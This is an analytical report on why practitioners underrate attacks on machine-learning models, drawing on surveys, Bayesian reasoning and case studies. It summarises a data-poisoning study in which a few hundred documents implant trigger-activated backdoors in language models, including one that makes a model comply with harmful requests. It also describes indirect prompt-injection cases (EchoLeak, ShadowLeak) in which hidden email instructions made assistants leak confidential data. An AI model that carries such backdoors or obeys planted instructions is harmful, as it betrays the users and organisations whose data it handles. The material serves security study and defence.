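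The calculation understates the chance of noticing the attack, because it treats every payment separately. The thief in the example keeps to one type of merchant at one hour. If there are normally 2,000 such payments a month, the detector will raise about 20 false alerts, and the attack will increase the total to about 200 alerts. An analyst could spot this jump without checking any single payment. This method works less well if the thief varies the merchant and the hour, or makes only a few payments.

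### When attackers adapt to the detector

A detector that catches 90 per cent of attacks in a test may catch far fewer from someone who knows about it. Reviewing earlier research, Mink and colleagues (2023) noted that many defences against altered inputs, including detectors, had worked against known techniques but failed once attackers took the defence into account. Three years earlier, Kumar and colleagues had pointed to research on how brittle detectors are, and Grosse and colleagues described most evasion defences as being in an arms race.

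A company should therefore ask how the supplier of a detector tested it. If the detector caught only 10 per cent of attacks instead of 90, the payment company would get just 20 true alerts among 10,000 false ones (last row of the table). Its staff might reasonably switch the detector off, and if they kept it on, they would still miss nine attacks in ten.

However, an attacker can only adapt by finding out what the detector flags. Researchers can run a detector thousands of times on their own computers, while the payment thief uses up a card number with each attempt. The company can make this harder by reviewing flagged payments later instead of declining them at once, but some of the money may be gone by then.

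Experts are less pessimistic about at least one kind of attack. In a study of offensive AI that Grosse and colleagues compare with their own survey, 22 experts, half of them academics, rated how easily a defender could detect or prevent various techniques. They rated evading a network's intrusion detection system as one of the easiest to defeat. The study's researchers suggested that this might be because attackers can't practice inside the network they want to enter. The experts thought model theft was much harder to stop.

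These ratings don't show how easy either attack is to notice, because they combine detection and prevention on a single scale. An attack that is easy to notice but impossible to stop could get the same rating as one that is impossible to notice. The panelists were also chosen for their expertise in AI and security, so their views may differ from those of the data scientists who would have to spot an attack on their own model.

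### What a quiet year shows

How much a year without a sighting should reassure a company depends on its chance of noticing an attack. Suppose the company thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that someone attacked its model during the year, before it considers whether anyone saw anything. Let d be the probability that it would notice such an attack, and assume that it never mistakes a harmless event for one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

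P(attack | nothing seen) = 0.3(1 − d) / [0.3(1 − d) + 0.7].

If the company would notice an attack only 10 per cent of the time, the result is 0.27/0.97, or about 28 per cent, so it has learned almost nothing from the quiet year. If it would notice 90 per cent of the time, the result is 0.03/0.73, or about 4 per cent, and it has good reason to be less worried.

The starting probability matters as well:

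| Probability before the quiet year | After it, if d = 10% | After it, if d = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 28% | 4% |
| 60% | 57% | 13% |

When detection is poor, a year without a detected attack gives people little reason to change their estimate of the risk. A manager who puts the chance of an attack at 2 per cent may be right, but needs a reason other than the lack of detected attacks, such as knowing that no outsider can reach the model. A colleague who puts it at 60 per cent also needs independent grounds, and another quiet year will not settle their disagreement.

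Several quiet years are better evidence than one, but the evidence can build slowly. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a company is attacked every year, and that it has an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing each attack. It would take about 22 quiet years to reduce the probability that it is a regular target to 4 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance of noticing each attack, it would take one. Even this estimate is optimistic if the cause of poor detection never changes. If the company misses attacks because its logs lack the necessary information, it will miss them every year, and more quiet years will add no evidence.

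Some attacks are also easier to notice than others. The payment company would sooner or later see a loss of 400,000 dollars in its accounts, even if it didn't understand the cause. Ten years without an unexplained loss of that size are therefore good evidence that nobody has carried out such an attack, but very poor evidence that nobody has copied the model or planted a backdoor that hasn't been triggered yet. This partly supports practitioners who rely on experience, because large losses contribute most to expected loss and are the hardest to overlook. Experience is less reassuring when the harm falls on someone else. For instance, if an attacker learns from a hospital's model that a patient was in a study of a rare disease, the hospital may see no loss in its accounts.

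However, a lack of sightings is never evidence that stealthy attacks are common. In the formula, the probability after a year without sightings can't exceed the original 30 per cent, whatever the value of d. If the company had no chance of noticing an attack, the probability would stay at 30 per cent.

Claims about unseen attacks therefore need other support. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that attacks on machine-learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise, but it cites another work for this and gives no number with the claim. Mink and colleagues write more cautiously that known incidents may understate the true number because attacks are difficult to detect. This is plausible, but it doesn't show how many attacks go undetected.

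### Claims of insecurity are hard to refute

People who warn about attacks have an advantage in this argument, because experience can rarely prove them wrong. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, showed that this problem affects computer security in general. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure, because an attack may still come later. For the same reason, no observation can disprove a prediction that an attack will happen if the prediction gives no date.

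Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gives the example of his own password, six lower-case characters that he had used at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident. Many security experts would call such a password unsafe, and his experience does not prove them wrong, because someone might still guess it next week.

Security advice cannot be refuted either. To refute the claim that a system needs a certain defence to be secure, someone would have to find a system that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. A newly discovered attack can add a defence to the list of recommendations, but even a long period without observed attacks cannot show that a defence is unnecessary. Herley argues that unnecessary measures therefore accumulate and that people have no systematic way to decide which measures are most important.

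Suppose a consultant tells the payment company that its fraud model is insecure without an evasion detector. The company declines to buy one and notices no trouble for five years. The consultant can say that the company was lucky or failed to notice the attacks. Either may be true, but the consultant could say the same after 50 years. Practitioners who give such warnings little weight aren't necessarily complacent, because a warning that fits every outcome does little to help them decide what to spend.

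The consultant could instead define insecurity by what attackers can do, not what they will do. This is easier to support, because researchers can demonstrate that an altered input fools a model. Herley replies that this does not solve the problem, since no observation shows that something can't happen. The definition also leaves open how often attackers do what they could do. Some security writers assume that attackers will use any available method, on the grounds that many computer attacks cost almost nothing. This is doubtful for the payment company, where the thief loses a stolen card with each failed attempt.

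An important exception to Herley's argument is a prediction with a time limit, which can fail. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely an attack was within 12 months, so in principle someone could compare their answers with what happened a year later. The consultant could also predict that at least one in ten companies without a detector will suffer an attack within the next year. That claim would be useful to a buyer because it could turn out to be wrong.

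Checking a prediction about attacks would still require someone to recognise them. Herley explicitly assumes that people know a bad outcome when it occurs, which is reasonable for an emptied bank account but much less so for a model that gives normal-looking answers. A practitioner who predicted a year without attacks could seem to be right only because nobody noticed one, so poor detection makes optimistic predictions hard to refute as well.

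A claim that is hard to refute may still be true, and a company can make a decision with rough estimates of an attack's probability and cost. It can at least estimate its chance of noticing an attack by having people attack the model and counting how often its staff detect the attempts. One of Grosse and colleagues' respondents had seen both poisoning and evasion in such an exercise. The estimate would help the company interpret a year in which it detected no attacks, but the company still would not know how many outsiders were trying.

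### Do practitioners mention poor detectability?

If people defend against what they have seen, hidden attacks will lead to few defences. This would fit Grosse and colleagues' finding that respondents who had experienced a circumvention had more safeguards (p = 0.012). However, experience did not predict concern about any of the individual attacks, such as evasion or poisoning.

The link between incidents and safeguards may exist because companies add safeguards after an incident, or because safeguards such as incident response help them notice incidents. Of the 24 respondents who reported a circumvention, 17 had seen more than one and eight more than four. Organisations that see repeated circumventions may be more attractive targets, or they may keep better watch. Most of these circumventions were not clearly attacks on models, so the link can't show that seeing an attack on a model leads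 a company to defend its models.

If both explanations are partly right, a company that doesn't look for attacks sees none and so has no reason to start looking. Its low concern would then come partly from poor detection, even if nobody there gave that as a reason.

Practitioners seem to rarely mention that attacks are hard to detect. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents why they considered each attack relevant or irrelevant. The most common reasons for irrelevance included that the attacker lacked access to the data, that the attack did not fit the use case, and that the attacker's motives were doubtful. Difficulty of detection was not among the five most frequent reasons for any of the four attacks analysed. Four respondents said they considered evasion more relevant because it is hard to defend against.

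It would be odd for practitioners to argue that an attack deserves low priority because they wouldn't notice it, since realising this gives them a reason to worry more. One organisation interviewed by Kumar and colleagues came closest to making this argument when it called traditional attacks a "known unknown" and attacks on its models an "unknown unknown". But it was describing how little it knew, not justifying inaction.

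The difficulty of noticing attacks therefore probably affects priorities mainly by keeping estimates of the threat low. People hear of few incidents, in their own organisation or elsewhere, and conclude that attacks are rare. The surveys fit this explanation but do not test it. A study could test it by asking the same people how likely they think an attack is and how likely they would be to notice one, then checking the second answer with a simulated attack.

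## Why do practitioners say the threat does not apply to them, and when are they right?

Practitioners who consider an attack on a model irrelevant usually say that outsiders can't reach the data or the model, that the attack doesn't suit what the model does, or that nobody would go to the trouble. Any of these can be a good reason, but whether it is correct depends on what the attack needs, and practitioners are sometimes wrong about that.

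### The reasons and how often people gave them

Grosse and colleagues collected such reasons in their survey of 139 practitioners. For each attack, respondents read a two-sentence description that did not name the attack, rated the attack's relevance and explained the rating in their own words. Two researchers sorted the explanations into categories. The table shows how often they agreed on a category for replies that called an attack irrelevant. A dash means the reason was not among the main ones for that attack.

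| Reason | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference | Model stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot reach the data | 14 | 11 | – | – |
| The attack does not fit the use case | 9 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Nobody would bother | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| The data are not sensitive | – | – | 9 | – |
| Outsiders cannot query the model | – | – | 3 | 7 |
| A defence is already in place | 5 | 4 | – | – |
| People check the training data | 5 | – | – | – |
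| The attack is too hard | 3 | 3 | – | 4 |
| All replies explaining irrelevance | 51 | 49 | 45 | 40 |

One reply could contain several reasons, and one person could reply about all four attacks, so the numbers count mentions, not people.

Respondents who considered an attack relevant also argued from their own circumstances. For poisoning, 69 replies called the attack relevant and 51 did not, and the most common reason for considering it relevant (10 mentions) was that it mattered in the respondent's application. One respondent, who used AI for security, thought that tampering with the training data was among the best ways to get past the system. A company that pools data from many users and a company that gathers its own can disagree about poisoning and both be right. Grosse and colleagues conclude that a threat model should always account for the particular system.

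It is less certain that practitioners judge their own circumstances well. Grosse and colleagues thought that the 18 respondents in healthcare might be more concerned than others about membership inference because their field handles sensitive data, but found no significant difference (p = 0.7). They warn that the test may have missed a real difference. Some of the 18 may also run models that no outsider can query. The researchers did not examine respondents' systems, so nobody knows how many of their reasons for dismissing the threat were correct.

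### Training data that outsiders cannot reach

In 14 replies, practitioners gave the reason that no outsider could insert or change training records or their labels. This is the right condition, because an outsider who can do neither cannot poison the model. The most convincing example came from a respondent whose organisation trained its model on data from its own clinical studies. To poison that model, an outsider would have to interfere with a study in progress or break into the database that holds the results. Ordinary access control is the right protection against a break-in, so this organisation has good reason to give poisoning low priority.

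This reason does not cover people who already have access. The partner company's workers sabotaged the data they were labelling, and a password would not have kept them out because they needed access to do their job.

Some practitioners also call data internal without knowing where it came from. Several of the data scientists whom Mink and colleagues interviewed considered their data safe because it was internal, although they did not know whether anything protected it. One, who built models that summarise clients' contracts, said, "We just get it from [the client] and then we train." The contracts were internal to the client, but the other parties to them had presumably written some of the text.

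The payment company could make the same mistake. Only its employees can open its database of past payments, but each record describes a payment that somebody outside the company chose to make. The thief can't edit the records but can add to them by paying. The company therefore needs to know whose actions can create records, as well as who can open the database.

In five replies, practitioners relied on people to check the data. This can work for a few hundred medical images. But if the payment company wanted to train a model on 100,000 customer messages, reading them at ten seconds each would take about 278 hours, or seven working weeks, and a tired reader could easily miss an odd string of characters.

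### How many documents it takes to poison a language model

A company that does use outside data may reply that outsiders supply only a tiny share of it, and a few bad records would seem to get lost among millions. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this reasoning on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

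Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, so poisoning a larger model, which trains on more text, would take many more documents. Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of documents matters instead of the percentage. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The largest model therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which trained the model to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

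The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, after the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant that the output had visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. If an attacker had to control 0.1 per cent of the text, as was previously assumed, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

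The result also held for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished language model to a particular task. This is closer to what an ordinary company might do. The researchers fine-tuned the openly available model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack if the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. Without the trigger, the model refused such requests and did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned model. The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

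These experiments leave large gaps, so Souly and colleagues do not claim to have shown a complete attack on a real product. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes in its account of the study that earlier work found it harder to make models write insecure code or drop their safeguards. It is unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for much larger models. Developers normally train a language model further after it has learned from raw text, and the team did not test whether a backdoor from the earlier stage would survive this. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.

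Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting any chosen document into the training set, not writing enough of them. Someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer. This partly supports practitioners who say they are safe because outsiders can't reach their data. A company that really controls all its training data has as good a reason as before to say the threat does not apply to it. But the study undermines the argument that outsiders supply too small a share of the data to matter.

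Getting text into a public training set may not be very hard. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of the text in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27 per cent of one widely used collection of training text, more than 1,600 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model. The estimate is not evidence that anyone has done this. The findings also concern language models, and they don't show that a fraud model trained on payment records can be backdoored with 250 payments.

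Few companies train a language model from scratch. Most download or rent one, and may then fine-tune it on their own data. If such a company claims that outsiders cannot access its training data, it is talking about the data it added. It usually knows little about the billions of words the model was trained on before that, or about whether someone altered the model before publishing it. Souly and colleagues point out that even the fine-tuning data may come from outside contractors, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning through the web.

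### Inputs that anyone can send

In eleven replies, practitioners cited lack of access to data as a reason to dismiss evasion, but evasion requires access only to an input, not to the training data. Grosse and colleagues judged that five respondents had confused the two, since they argued against evasion by describing their training data. One wrote that "training data is usually high quality", which may well be true but would not prevent evasion.

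An engineer in Mink and colleagues' study, who worked at a data-science contracting company, made a similar mistake. The engineer thought evasion was possible only if someone got deep into the company's internal systems and changed the data there, and was not very concerned because an intruder who got that far would cause larger problems. But the company offered its models through a public interface, so users could send altered inputs and see the answers without breaking into anything.

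The case shows how someone can hear about an attack, understand its aim and still dismiss it because of an error about what the attacker needs. The engineer's reason was wrong, but the interviewers didn't attack the company's models, so the case doesn't show whether an attack would have worked or how much harm a wrong answer would have done.

The defences that respondents mentioned can also fail to stop attackers who supply the data themselves. One respondent considered evasion irrelevant because the company limited changes to its data with multifactor logins, access controls, logging and encryption. These measures make it hard to alter an input after it arrives, but they do not stop a customer from altering it before sending it. Another respondent, who worked with podcasts, argued that an attacker would have to corrupt the audio at more than one distributor because several stored it. This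 would hinder someone tampering with another person's podcast, but podcasters can change their own recordings before uploading them.

When the input comes from inside the company, lack of access is a sound reason to dismiss the threat. One of Mink and colleagues' participants worked on detecting faulty car parts with internal production data. To attack that system, an outsider would have to place a part on the production line or alter the inspection equipment. That reason would no longer hold if the manufacturer began using the same model to inspect parts from its suppliers, because a supplier with a batch of bad parts would control the input and could profit from a wrong answer.

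### Models that outsiders cannot query

Model stealing and membership inference both require the attacker to see a model's answers. "We don't offer API's to our models," one respondent wrote about stealing, meaning that no outside program could send them queries. In that case neither attack applies, provided no outsider sees the answers in another way.

The condition is not always simple to apply, as the payment company shows. It has no public interface to its fraud model, but every customer learns whether a payment went through. Someone could in principle copy the model by making thousands of payments, but this would be slow and expensive because each query costs money or uses up a stolen card and returns only "approved" or "declined". The company is right to worry little about it. If it started selling detailed fraud scores to shops, a competitor could open a shop account and collect answers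 far more cheaply.

Mink and colleagues interviewed a banking manager whose clients could query the bank's models. The bank had trained these models on sensitive financial data to predict property prices and credit scores, among other things. The manager was mostly worried about data breaches and felt that the security team would be the first line of defence against any attack. But a security team can keep strangers out of the bank's systems without limiting what a client learns from the models' answers. Mink and colleagues point out that an untrustworthy client might extract information about the training data unless the bank uses protections designed to prevent this.

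General security still gives some protection here. The bank presumably knows who its clients are, can close their accounts and may be able to sue them. An anonymous attacker on the internet has much less reason to fear these measures. Whether that protection is enough depends on how many clients there are, how many queries they can send and how much they can learn from the answers. The manager did not reach the conclusion by considering these factors, at least not in the interview.

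#### Data that are not sensitive

In nine replies, practitioners dismissed membership inference because the training data were not sensitive. One respondent said that the data were "publicly available anyway". An attacker gains nothing if the records are public and knowing that the company used them does no harm. But poisoning becomes easier if the public can also edit the source of those data, so practitioners should not assume that a reason for dismissing one attack applies to another.

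Other practitioners accept that the data are sensitive but think only of the database. A data scientist in Mink and colleagues' study said that the data shouldn't get leaked and that there was nothing "specific to models" to worry about. Several participants understood the privacy risk of training on confidential records but did not see that a trained model can reveal something about those records even if nobody gets into the database.

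#### What "not relevant in our use case" can mean

Practitioners' most common reason for giving membership inference and model stealing low priority was that the threat did not apply to them (10 and 13 mentions, respectively), but their arguments varied greatly in quality. One respondent said that membership inference was unlikely because the organisation trained its models on old news and used them on new items. But the attack targets the training data, so using the models on new items doesn't prevent it. The respondent may still have been right not to worry, because published news is already public.

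On model stealing, one respondent argued that an outsider would lack the specialist knowledge to interpret the model's output. This rules out many thieves, but probably not a competitor in the same field, who would have the knowledge and the most to gain from a copy. In three other replies, respondents said that their company replaced its models so often that an old one had little value. That argument is good if a thief only wants to use the copy, but weaker if the thief wants to practise evasion on the copy, because an input that fools last month's model may also fool this month's.

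Another respondent expected to install the model on customers' own devices, where an attacker could inspect it anyway, so stealing it through queries would indeed be pointless. But an attacker who has the whole model can use it to prepare evasions without sending the company any suspicious queries. How a company uses its model can thus make one attack irrelevant and another easier, and a single rating of "the threat" would hide this difference.

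### Security as another field, or another company's job

The reasons so far are about particular systems, but some practitioners believe more generally that security has nothing to do with machine learning. One data engineer in Mink and colleagues' study called computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields". Another participant, an analyst who predicted economic trends for a government, had never come across security in a machine-learning course and focused only on building models and making predictions.

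This belief can't be correct as a general rule, because an attack such as evasion exploits the model itself. But it describes these people's training and work fairly accurately. Their courses did not cover attacks, and many knew nobody who could explain them. Even after the interviewers gave a definition and several examples, some participants misunderstood what an attacker would need or which defence would help, and only a detailed discussion could correct this. A short warning to staff may therefore produce misconceptions as well as concern.

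But one participant, a data scientist at a defence contractor, said that the team saw such attacks "all the time". Some of its data suppliers doubted this, and the team had to tell them that the attacks were real and not just something from a research paper. The participant also thought that commercial companies had other concerns and that the subject sounded like a bogeyman to many engineers. This is one person's account of classified work, so outsiders can't check it, but a military model plausibly has more determined opponents than one that forecasts sales.

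Other organisations accepted that models need protection but assumed that their suppliers had provided it. Of the 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues interviewed for their 2020 study, 16 built models with software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, 10 used machine learning as a service from a cloud provider, and only 2 built their systems from scratch. Many security analysts expected the libraries' algorithms to resist attacks already. Kumar and colleagues suggest that these analysts were used to traditional software and assumed that companies as large as Google and Facebook had tested what they released.

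This assumption is sensible for traditional software. A flaw in a widely used program is usually a coding mistake, which the supplier can fix for everyone with the same update. A machine-learning library, however, provides a procedure for training models. Evasion exploits a weakness in what a model has learned from its examples, so a library with no coding errors can still produce a model that an altered input fools. The library's supplier has never seen the payment company's fraud model and can't correct it. In 2020, according to Kumar and colleagues, TensorFlow was the only library with collected security guidance, which mostly concerned traditional attacks. It also linked to tools for testing models against the newer kind, but developers had to choose to use them.

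A cloud provider can do more because it runs the model as well as supplying the software. It can limit queries, look for suspicious patterns across many customers and replace a weak model. One organisation told Kumar and colleagues that it used machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. That expectation is reasonable if the provider has promised robust algorithms and tested them against the relevant attack. If the organisation has only assumed this protection, the provider may be expecting customers to protect their own applications.

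Four of the organisations picked backdoors, which a malicious supplier can build into a model, as the attack that would affect them most. None picked the other three options that concern suppliers, which were attacks on the machine-learning supply chain, flaws in other software the system depends on, and a malicious provider that recovers training data. Each organisation could pick only one attack, so some may have been worried about suppliers but more worried about something else. The picks are therefore weak evidence of how much the organisations trusted their suppliers, although nearly all of them relied on outside software or services.

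Some practitioners still wanted suppliers to solve the problem in 2023. When Mink and colleagues asked how participants would add a defence, one said they would look for a ready-made software package and another said they would first look at what Google Cloud offered. None of the 21 participants knew of or had used such a tool.

### Language models that read what outsiders write

The 2020 interviews and Grosse and colleagues' survey took place before language models were common at work, when someone could reasonably equate access to a model with access to its interface. Indirect prompt injection has made that assumption much less safe. Besides emails and web pages, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists documents, database records and answers from other software as places where an attacker could put instructions.

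Suppose the payment company gives a language model access to its complaints inbox and lets it issue refunds. Anyone with an email address can now try to influence that model, whereas previously only people who made payments or worked at the company could influence any of its models. The company may not notice that more people can now try, because the new assistant has no public interface and the company didn't train it.

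#### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, showed that this can happen in a widely used product. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by the middle of 2024. It answers employees' questions using the emails and files they are allowed to read, and outsiders can't query it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found the flaw, which they named EchoLeak.

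*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker only had to send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and pass confidential information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything, and the answer gave no clear sign of a leak. The attack did need the employee to use Copilot in the ordinary way, and a company that had not connected Copilot to its email would not have been vulnerable.

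Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025. Both companies made it public on 11 June. Microsoft said that customers didn't have to do anything and that there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against them. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). These scores measure how bad an attack could be, not how likely anyone is to attempt it.

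Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone weaponised prompt injection to take data out of an AI system in real use, but the people who took the data were researchers demonstrating the attack, and there is no known victim. EchoLeak was also not the first flaw of its type in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one from February 2024 in which an email could make Copilot collect information from a user's inbox and hide it in a link. That attack worked only if the user clicked the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

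A Copilot customer in early 2025 could truthfully have given several of the reasons in Grosse and colleagues' survey. No outsider could query the assistant or reach the company's files, and the customer had defences such as passwords and a spam filter. None of this would have stopped the researchers' email, which contained no malware and could look like normal business correspondence. The customer had better reason to rely on its supplier. Although the researchers got past Microsoft's filter against prompt injection, Microsoft then repaired the flaw for everyone. But for about four months, customers depended entirely on Microsoft to repair a flaw they didn't know about.

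A similar flaw, which *Compositional Threat Analysis* calls ShadowLeak, appeared in ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes reports. If a user had connected the tool to Gmail, an email with hidden instructions could make it find private information in the inbox and send it to an outside address. Because the tool ran on the service's own computers, the leak might not show up in the records of the user's browser or employer. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was fixed in early August. There was again no evidence of a campaign against real users.

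#### Differences between products

By 2026, many programmers were using language models that can read a project's files and run commands. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, assessed seven such tools, mainly to find out whether an attacker could influence them through the descriptions of other tools that they connect to. They rated the risk from existing studies and reports:

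| Tool | Risk |
|---|---|
| Claude Desktop, Claude Code | Low to medium |
| Gemini CLI | Medium |
| Cursor, Continue | Medium to high |
| Cline | High |
| Langflow | Low to high |

The ratings are judgements, not measured probabilities, and a software update could change any of them. They are mainly useful for the conditions they were based on. Huang and colleagues considered a tool safer if it kept the user's instructions separate from retrieved text, and if it asked a person before acting. They considered it riskier if it could act on untrusted text without oversight. A developer who says that prompt injection doesn't apply to a coding assistant may therefore be nearly right about one product or set of permissions and wrong about another.

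Human approval is also less reliable than it sounds. Cursor normally asks the user to approve a command before running it, but Huang and colleagues note that people get tired of clicking and may approve a long list without reading it. The five respondents who relied on people to check their training data could have the same problem.

The 2026 survey of agent security cites a study of coding assistants, including Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, in which such attacks succeeded 50 to 80 per cent of the time. These rates come from researchers' tests, so they don't measure how likely a company is to be attacked, and they won't necessarily hold for other attacks or permissions.

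### Would anyone bother?

Respondents expressed doubt about the attacker 21 times across the four attacks, 15 of them in replies about poisoning or evasion. One wrote about poisoning, "We do not think any actor would be sufficiently motivated to attempt it." This reason differs from lack of access because it leaves open that an attack may be possible. The doubt is often sensible. For example, an attacker who could spoil a company's forecast of next month's postal deliveries would have trouble making money from it.

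But people have motives that a company may not think of. A list of likely attackers with only thieves and competitors on it would have left out the partner company's labellers, who felt threatened by automation. Motives also change when the model's job changes. Nobody gains much by fooling a model that suggests which invoices an accountant should read first, but if the company later lets it pay invoices automatically, every dishonest supplier has a reason to try. One respondent seemed aware that motives can change, and wrote about membership inference, "I can't (yet) see how anyone would stand to gain from this".

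Doubts about an attacker's motive are strongest when the attacker has to prepare an attack for one particular company. Indirect prompt injection may not require this. *AgentCanary* (2026), which tests how well AI agents withstand attacks, argues that the main danger of indirect injection is its persistence and scale, not its success in a single attempt. An attacker can plant instructions in one shared web page or document, and every agent that reads it later may encounter them.

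Suppose an attacker spends 1,000 dollars preparing a page with malicious instructions for AI agents, and earns 20 dollars from each agent that follows them. Nobody would spend that much to attack a single company, but the attacker makes a profit if more than 50 agents follow the instructions. A small company may therefore be right that nobody would target it, and still be harmed because its agent read the page. This example shows only when the attack would be profitable, not whether criminals would consider it easier than sending ordinary phishing emails.

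### When each reason holds

| Reason | Condition that makes it true | Change that makes it false |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot reach the training data | The company gathers and labels all the data itself | It retrains on customer activity, hires outside labellers or starts from a downloaded model |
| Outsiders cannot alter the input | The input comes from the company's own records or equipment | The company opens an interface or accepts customers' files |
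| Outsiders cannot query the model | No outsider sees its answers, and it reads nothing that outsiders write | The company gives clients access or connects the model to email or the web |
| The data are not sensitive | Knowing that a record was in the training set harms nobody | The company adds customer or patient records |
| The use case does not fit | Success would give an attacker nothing useful in this application | The company uses the model for another purpose |
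| Nobody would bother | An attack would cost more than any likely attacker could gain | The model begins to control money, or one attack can reach many companies |
| General security is enough | An attacker would have to break in first | Ordinary users or senders of email can influence the model |
| The supplier has dealt with it | The supplier tests for the attack and controls the part at risk | The customer adds its own data, tools or permissions |

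## Why do they expect a wrong decision to cost little?

Every model in use makes mistakes, and a company that keeps using one has at least implicitly accepted their cost. Practitioners who expect an attack may still give it low priority if they think it would only add a few mistakes of the usual kind. There is little direct evidence that they think this. The reasoning fails when an attacker can choose the expensive mistakes, but it has some merit, because protecting a model also costs money, sometimes more than the attack would.

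### What practitioners say about cost

Practitioners who called an attack relevant often named a loss. The table shows how often they did so in the survey by Grosse and colleagues, counting only mentions that both researchers agreed on. A dash means the paper gives no number.

| Harm | Poisoning | Evasion | Membership inference | Model stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 4 | 4 | – | – |
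| Financial loss | 3 | – | – | 4 |
| Lost intellectual property | – | – | – | 8 |
| Harm to the business in general | – | – | – | 5 |
| Profit for a competitor | – | – | – | 5 |
| Leaked business information | – | – | 3 | 3 |
| Data breach | – | – | 21 | – |
| Breaking regulations | – | – | 3 | – |
| Unfairness or bias | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| All replies explaining relevance | 69 | 54 | 45 | 45 |

Respondents seem to have found it easiest to name a loss when the attacker would take something the company owned or had to keep secret. One thought poisoning could cause "catastrophic increased spending", and another noted the cost of training a large network that someone else then copies. But only 7 mentions in 213 replies concerned financial loss as such. Most of the other harms would cost money too, though the questionnaire did not ask how much.

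Kumar and colleagues heard similar worries in their 2020 interviews. A large retailer feared that somebody would work out its proprietary algorithm, and a bank wanted to protect the client and employee data in its models but had no plan for doing so. One machine-learning engineer did not expect any system to be immune and wanted to know the worst that could happen if someone fooled it. The engineer evidently didn't have that information, which a company needs to decide how much priority to give attacks.

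Other practitioners could not see what an attacker would gain. In *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the interview study by Bieringer and colleagues, a participant who worked in medicine wondered what anybody could achieve by fooling the model.

However, an attacker's gain can differ greatly from the victim's loss. The Twitter users who taught Tay to be abusive gained little but amusement, while Microsoft lost a product and some of its reputation. The payment thief would gain only 200,000 dollars by reselling 400,000 dollars' worth of goods at half price. A wrong diagnosis could seriously harm a patient without profiting anyone. Practitioners who doubt that an attacker would gain anything therefore have a reason to consider an attack unlikely, but they can't conclude that it would do little harm.

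### Has anyone asked them directly?

None of the studies described so far asked people who run models how much money a successful attack would cost them. Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would affect an organisation most, which gives a ranking but no amount. Thurner and colleagues had security staff rate consequences from 1 (low) to 3 (high), but only for five risks of using language models in security work, none of which was an attack on the models.

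Low loss is also missing from the five most common reasons Grosse and colleagues' respondents gave for dismissing each attack. The researchers sorted the replies into categories. Eleven of these cover kinds of harm, from reputational damage to human harm, but none covers attacks that would do little harm. The researchers developed the categories from the replies, so presumably few respondents said outright that an attack would do little harm. But they could also have put a reply such as "it wouldn't matter much" under "general irrelevance" or "not relevant in use case".

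In nine replies, practitioners said that their training data were not sensitive, and in three that their models were soon out of date. Both reasons suggest that a successful attacker would do the company little harm, but they do not show that practitioners expect little harm from a wrong decision. The replies concerned membership inference and model stealing, neither of which makes a model decide wrongly.

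The claim that practitioners expect a wrong decision to have minor consequences is mostly an inference from how they judge their models. The data scientists Mink and colleagues interviewed typically used measures of average performance, which don't reflect how serious each error is.

### Why the belief comes naturally

A company that knows its error rate can estimate the cost of its errors by multiplying their number by their average cost. For the payment company, this gives the usual 50,000 dollars a month. This is a sensible way to budget, because over many errors the cheap and the expensive ones largely balance out. If the payment amounts have a standard deviation of 100 dollars, 200 extra errors spread at random would cost 10,000 dollars on average, and usually between about 7,000 and 13,000. After years of such months, a manager has good reason to expect small, steady losses.

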